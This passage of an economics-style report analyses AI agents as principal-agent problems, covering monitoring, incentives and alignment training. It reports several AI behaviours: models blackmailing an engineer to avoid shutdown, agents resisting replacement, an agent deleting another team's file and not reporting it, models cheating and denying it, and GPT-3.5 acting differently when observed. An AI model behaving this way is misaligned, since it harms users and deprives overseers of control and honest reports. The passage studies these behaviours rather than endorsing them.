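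Later work supports Hanson's view that such models are worth building, but not his optimism. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, for example, shows that the same imperfect reward can be beneficial with a limited agent and catastrophic with a very capable one.

Part of the dispute was a misunderstanding. When Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario implied enormous rents, he said it didn't. In his scenario, AI agents would earn ordinary rents, accumulate them, and gradually gain more influence over the future than people have. Agency theory doesn't cover what agents do with their savings. If an agent buys a gun with its wages and shoots the principal, economists don't count the shooting as rent. Hanson and Christiano agree that rents matter, because without them the wealth that AI creates would go to its owners.

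### Why imperfect monitoring creates rents

Carlier and Davidson first wrote that agents will earn rents when their interests diverge from the principal's and monitoring is imperfect. A commenter, Wei Dai, asked why agents competing for a job wouldn't bid down their pay until no rent remained, and pointed to a standard model with hidden actions and no rent. Carlier and Davidson changed "will" to "could" and explained that perfect monitoring removes rents because a principal who could see shirking would write a punishment for it into the contract, and so wouldn't need to pay extra. This doesn't explain why competition might fail to remove rents when monitoring is imperfect.

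Suppose that, in the contract from the introduction, a rival agent offers to work for a bonus of 2 instead of 3. It would then make only a moderate effort, leaving the principal with 3 instead of 3.5, so the principal would reject the offer. Competition removes the rent only if agents can pay for the job. An agent with savings could pay 0.5 in advance for the right to earn the bonus of 3, which would reduce its expected profit to zero. The rent therefore depends on both a hidden action and a limit on what the agent can pay.

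An AI agent has no money, but its supplier usually does, so customers could ask suppliers to bid for contracts or put down a deposit. This would reduce rents without extra monitoring. Carlier and Davidson add that AI agents are easy to copy, which should strengthen competition, but that harder tasks and weaker monitoring would raise rents.

They also point out that an agent can get rich from rents only if it can keep them, and that people switch some AI systems off after each job.

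### Tests of observation and incentives

Agency problems arise when the agent has private information and goals that differ from the principal's. Rauba and colleagues argue that agents in groups of language models have private information by design. When one model delegates to several others, each reads its own documents within a limited context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and the supervising model doesn't automatically see what they read. Whether agents respond to rewards and checks is a separate question that only experiments can answer.

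Phelps and Ranson (2023) ran an early experiment in *Of Models and Tin Men*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to buy a car for a customer who preferred an electric one, and told the models that they also represented the oil company Shell. The models could choose a Tesla for 40,000 dollars or a petrol Porsche for 50,000. Phelps and Ranson varied who would see the model's explanation of its choice.

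GPT-3.5 chose the Porsche in 62–77 per cent of its answers when Shell would see the explanation, and almost never when Shell wouldn't. GPT-4 chose the Porsche nearly every time in both cases. Monitoring by Shell therefore changed GPT-3.5's behaviour, at the customer's expense, but hardly affected GPT-4's. Both models are long out of date, and in one condition the published figures cover only 18 of 30 trials. Still, the contrast suggests that a principal can't assume an agent will respond to monitoring and has to test the one it uses.

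*Incentive-Responsive Agents* tests promises of reward on two recent models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The 60 tasks covered scheduling, table calculations, questions about documents, and planning, and a program could check every answer. Half of the 240 runs included a message telling the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. Half used a richer set-up, which sent the more valuable tasks to the larger model with more room for reasoning, and gave every task an outside check and one retry. The table shows how many tasks the models solved.

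| Set-up | Neutral instructions | Promise of a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, one attempt | 54 of 60 | 52 of 60 |
| Richer set-up | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

The promise had no detectable effect, but the test could easily have missed a modest one. The smaller model solved nearly every task outside scheduling, so almost all the room for improvement was in the 15 scheduling tasks. It solved 9 of those without the promise and 8 with it. Nothing happened to the model when it succeeded or failed, so the result is evidence about the effect of a sentence in the instructions, not about how an agent would respond to a reward it had learned to expect.

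The richer set-up solved everything, at 4.8 times the cost. This isn't evidence that agents respond to incentives either, because the principal bought a larger AI model, more thinking, a check and a second attempt all at once, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. In the basic principal-agent model, the check is part of m, while the larger AI model is a different agent.

The paper's larger gains come from simulated workloads of 3,000 tasks. A full incentive scheme, with tenure, graded permissions, audits and a choice of model for each task, raised the value obtained per unit of cost from 7.1 to 16.7 and cut the share of false claims of success from 33 to 11.5 per cent. But the simulated agent responds to incentives because its author programmed it to. It also has a built-in preference for effort only under the full scheme. That preference alone would produce an effort of 0.3,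 more than half of the 0.56 reported in the simulation.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* also argues that a lasting relationship can substitute for monitoring, because an agent that values future jobs won't risk losing them. The paper's formula assumes that slacking always ends the relationship and that hard work never does. In an example made for this report, the principal checks half of all jobs, pays 10 for each success it confirms, and dismisses the agent after any failure it finds. Hard work succeeds 70 per cent of the time and costs the agent 1.5, while slacking succeeds 50 per cent of the time and costs nothing.

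The paper's formula implies that the agent works hard if it values the next job at least 20 per cent as much as the current one. Accounting for agents that work hard but fail, and agents that slack off without being punished, raises the threshold to 80 per cent. The threshold falls to zero if the principal checks three quarters of the jobs, so monitoring and a lasting relationship are still substitutes, but the relationship is a much weaker substitute than the formula implies.

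The 240 runs couldn't measure how much a real agent values its next job, because each run was a single job with none after it. In the simulation, removing tenure changed the return by only 0.1 per cent. The paper acknowledges that tenure could also backfire, because an agent that values its future has a reason to resist replacement.

### What alignment training buys

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) measured how much training reduces misbehaviour of this kind. In its fictional tests, an AI agent could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage a competitor's research, or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over the three tests, after different kinds of extra training.

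| Extra training data | Millions of tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar situations | 30 | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | 29 | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 | 1% |

Three of the rows (none, 29 million and 85 million tokens) are points on one curve, which shows steeply diminishing returns. The first 29 million tokens removed 19 percentage points of misbehaviour, and the next 56 million removed 2. According to a calculation made for this report, a curve of the form 1/(1 + a), as in the basic model's first worked case, fits these points well. When scaled to match the first two points, this curve predicts 1.1 per cent at 85 million tokens, while an exponential curve scaled the same way predicts 0.06 per cent.

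In the basic model, returns of this shape can give the principal a reason to combine alignment with monitoring, but three rounded figures are weak evidence for any particular curve.

The kind of data mattered more than the amount. Three million tokens of advice did as well as 85 million tokens of training on test-like cases. Having Claude rewrite each answer in the advice data to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) made the difference between 19 and 1 per cent. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that identical alignment training can produce different values, depending on which documents the model learned from beforehand. Treating alignment investment as a single quantity, a, therefore hides most of what a developer has to decide. The curve L(m, a) can still describe the best method known at the time, but it shifts whenever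 someone finds a better one.

The measured return on alignment spending also depends on the evaluation. Training on cases like the tests lowered the rate of misbehaviour in those tests but not in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. The multitask models would predict this effect. Some alignment spending can therefore make monitoring less informative while barely reducing the loss.

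The advice data carried over better, although it was very different from the tests. It contained only conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the model had no tools to misuse. The model trained on it also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in a broader assessment. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Gains from training on such documents also persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks for rewards.

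Success of this kind may not be typical. Kutasov and colleagues find that examples of good behaviour are often not enough by themselves, and they don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating. They ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku models, and have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. A principal who sees a good test score should therefore ask how closely the training resembled the test.

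### Cheating rates and capability

A customer who buys a finished agent usually can't see how well its developer has aligned it. Economists call this kind of problem, where only one side knows the quality of what it offers, *adverse selection*. In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which provides some of the missing information by publishing how often each of 20 models cheats on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In one example, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

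OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent.

Differences this large can change how much monitoring is worthwhile. Suppose a check costs 1 per job and prevents a loss of 50 whenever the agent would have cheated. If the test rates carry over to real work, the check prevents an average loss of 31.4 per job with Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 0.4 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so it is worth its cost only with Gemini. One would expect this if monitoring and alignment are substitutes, though the example assumes the check works equally well on both agents.

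The rates don't measure the return to alignment investment, because the tracker has no data on what developers spent. Every run with cheating also counts equally toward the rates, whereas L depends on the damage. For example, a run in which the agent deletes another team's file counts the same as one in which it takes a harmless shortcut.

Hanson's argument also raises the question of whether more capable agents cheat more. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to CyberScoop, the rate was unrelated to a model's capability, and researchers attribute cheating to training methods. That fits Hanson's expectation, since at a constant rate twice as much work produces twice as much cheating. Some other experiments found that reward hacking rises with capability, while others found that it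 falls.

None of this settles the dispute with Carlier and Davidson, because evaluators can count only the cheating they recognise, and the worry is about agents whose cheating the principal would not recognise. The agents' own accounts are little help. CyberScoop reports that models failed to acknowledge that they were cheating, and that fewer than half said it was wrong when a user challenged them.

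### No full curve yet

Nobody appears to have measured a full curve of loss against spending on monitoring or alignment, or how the two kinds of spending interact. The closest measurements each cover a few points on such a curve.

| Quantity in the models | Closest measurement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Return to alignment investment | Kutasov and colleagues: three amounts of one kind of data | Costs and losses in money, and results outside the tests |
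| Return to monitoring | Zhao and colleagues: two gates on a command-line agent | The cost of each gate, and more levels of strictness |
| Response to rewards | *Incentive-Responsive Agents*: a promise in the instructions | Rewards with real consequences |
| Value the agent puts on future jobs | None | An agent with a continuing job |
| Whether m and a are substitutes | None | Both varied in the same experiment |

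The last gap looks fairly easy to narrow. Researchers could take a model before and after alignment training, run each version with and without a gate on its actions, and record the harm in all four cases. The rough check from the introduction would show whether the training and the gate were substitutes or complements for that agent. Kutasov and colleagues already had models with and without the training, and Zhao and colleagues had the gates.

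Four cases would show the sign at only one level of spending, and several of the models predict that the sign changes at other levels. The tasks would also have to differ from the training data, because training on similar cases can make an agent look safer than it is.
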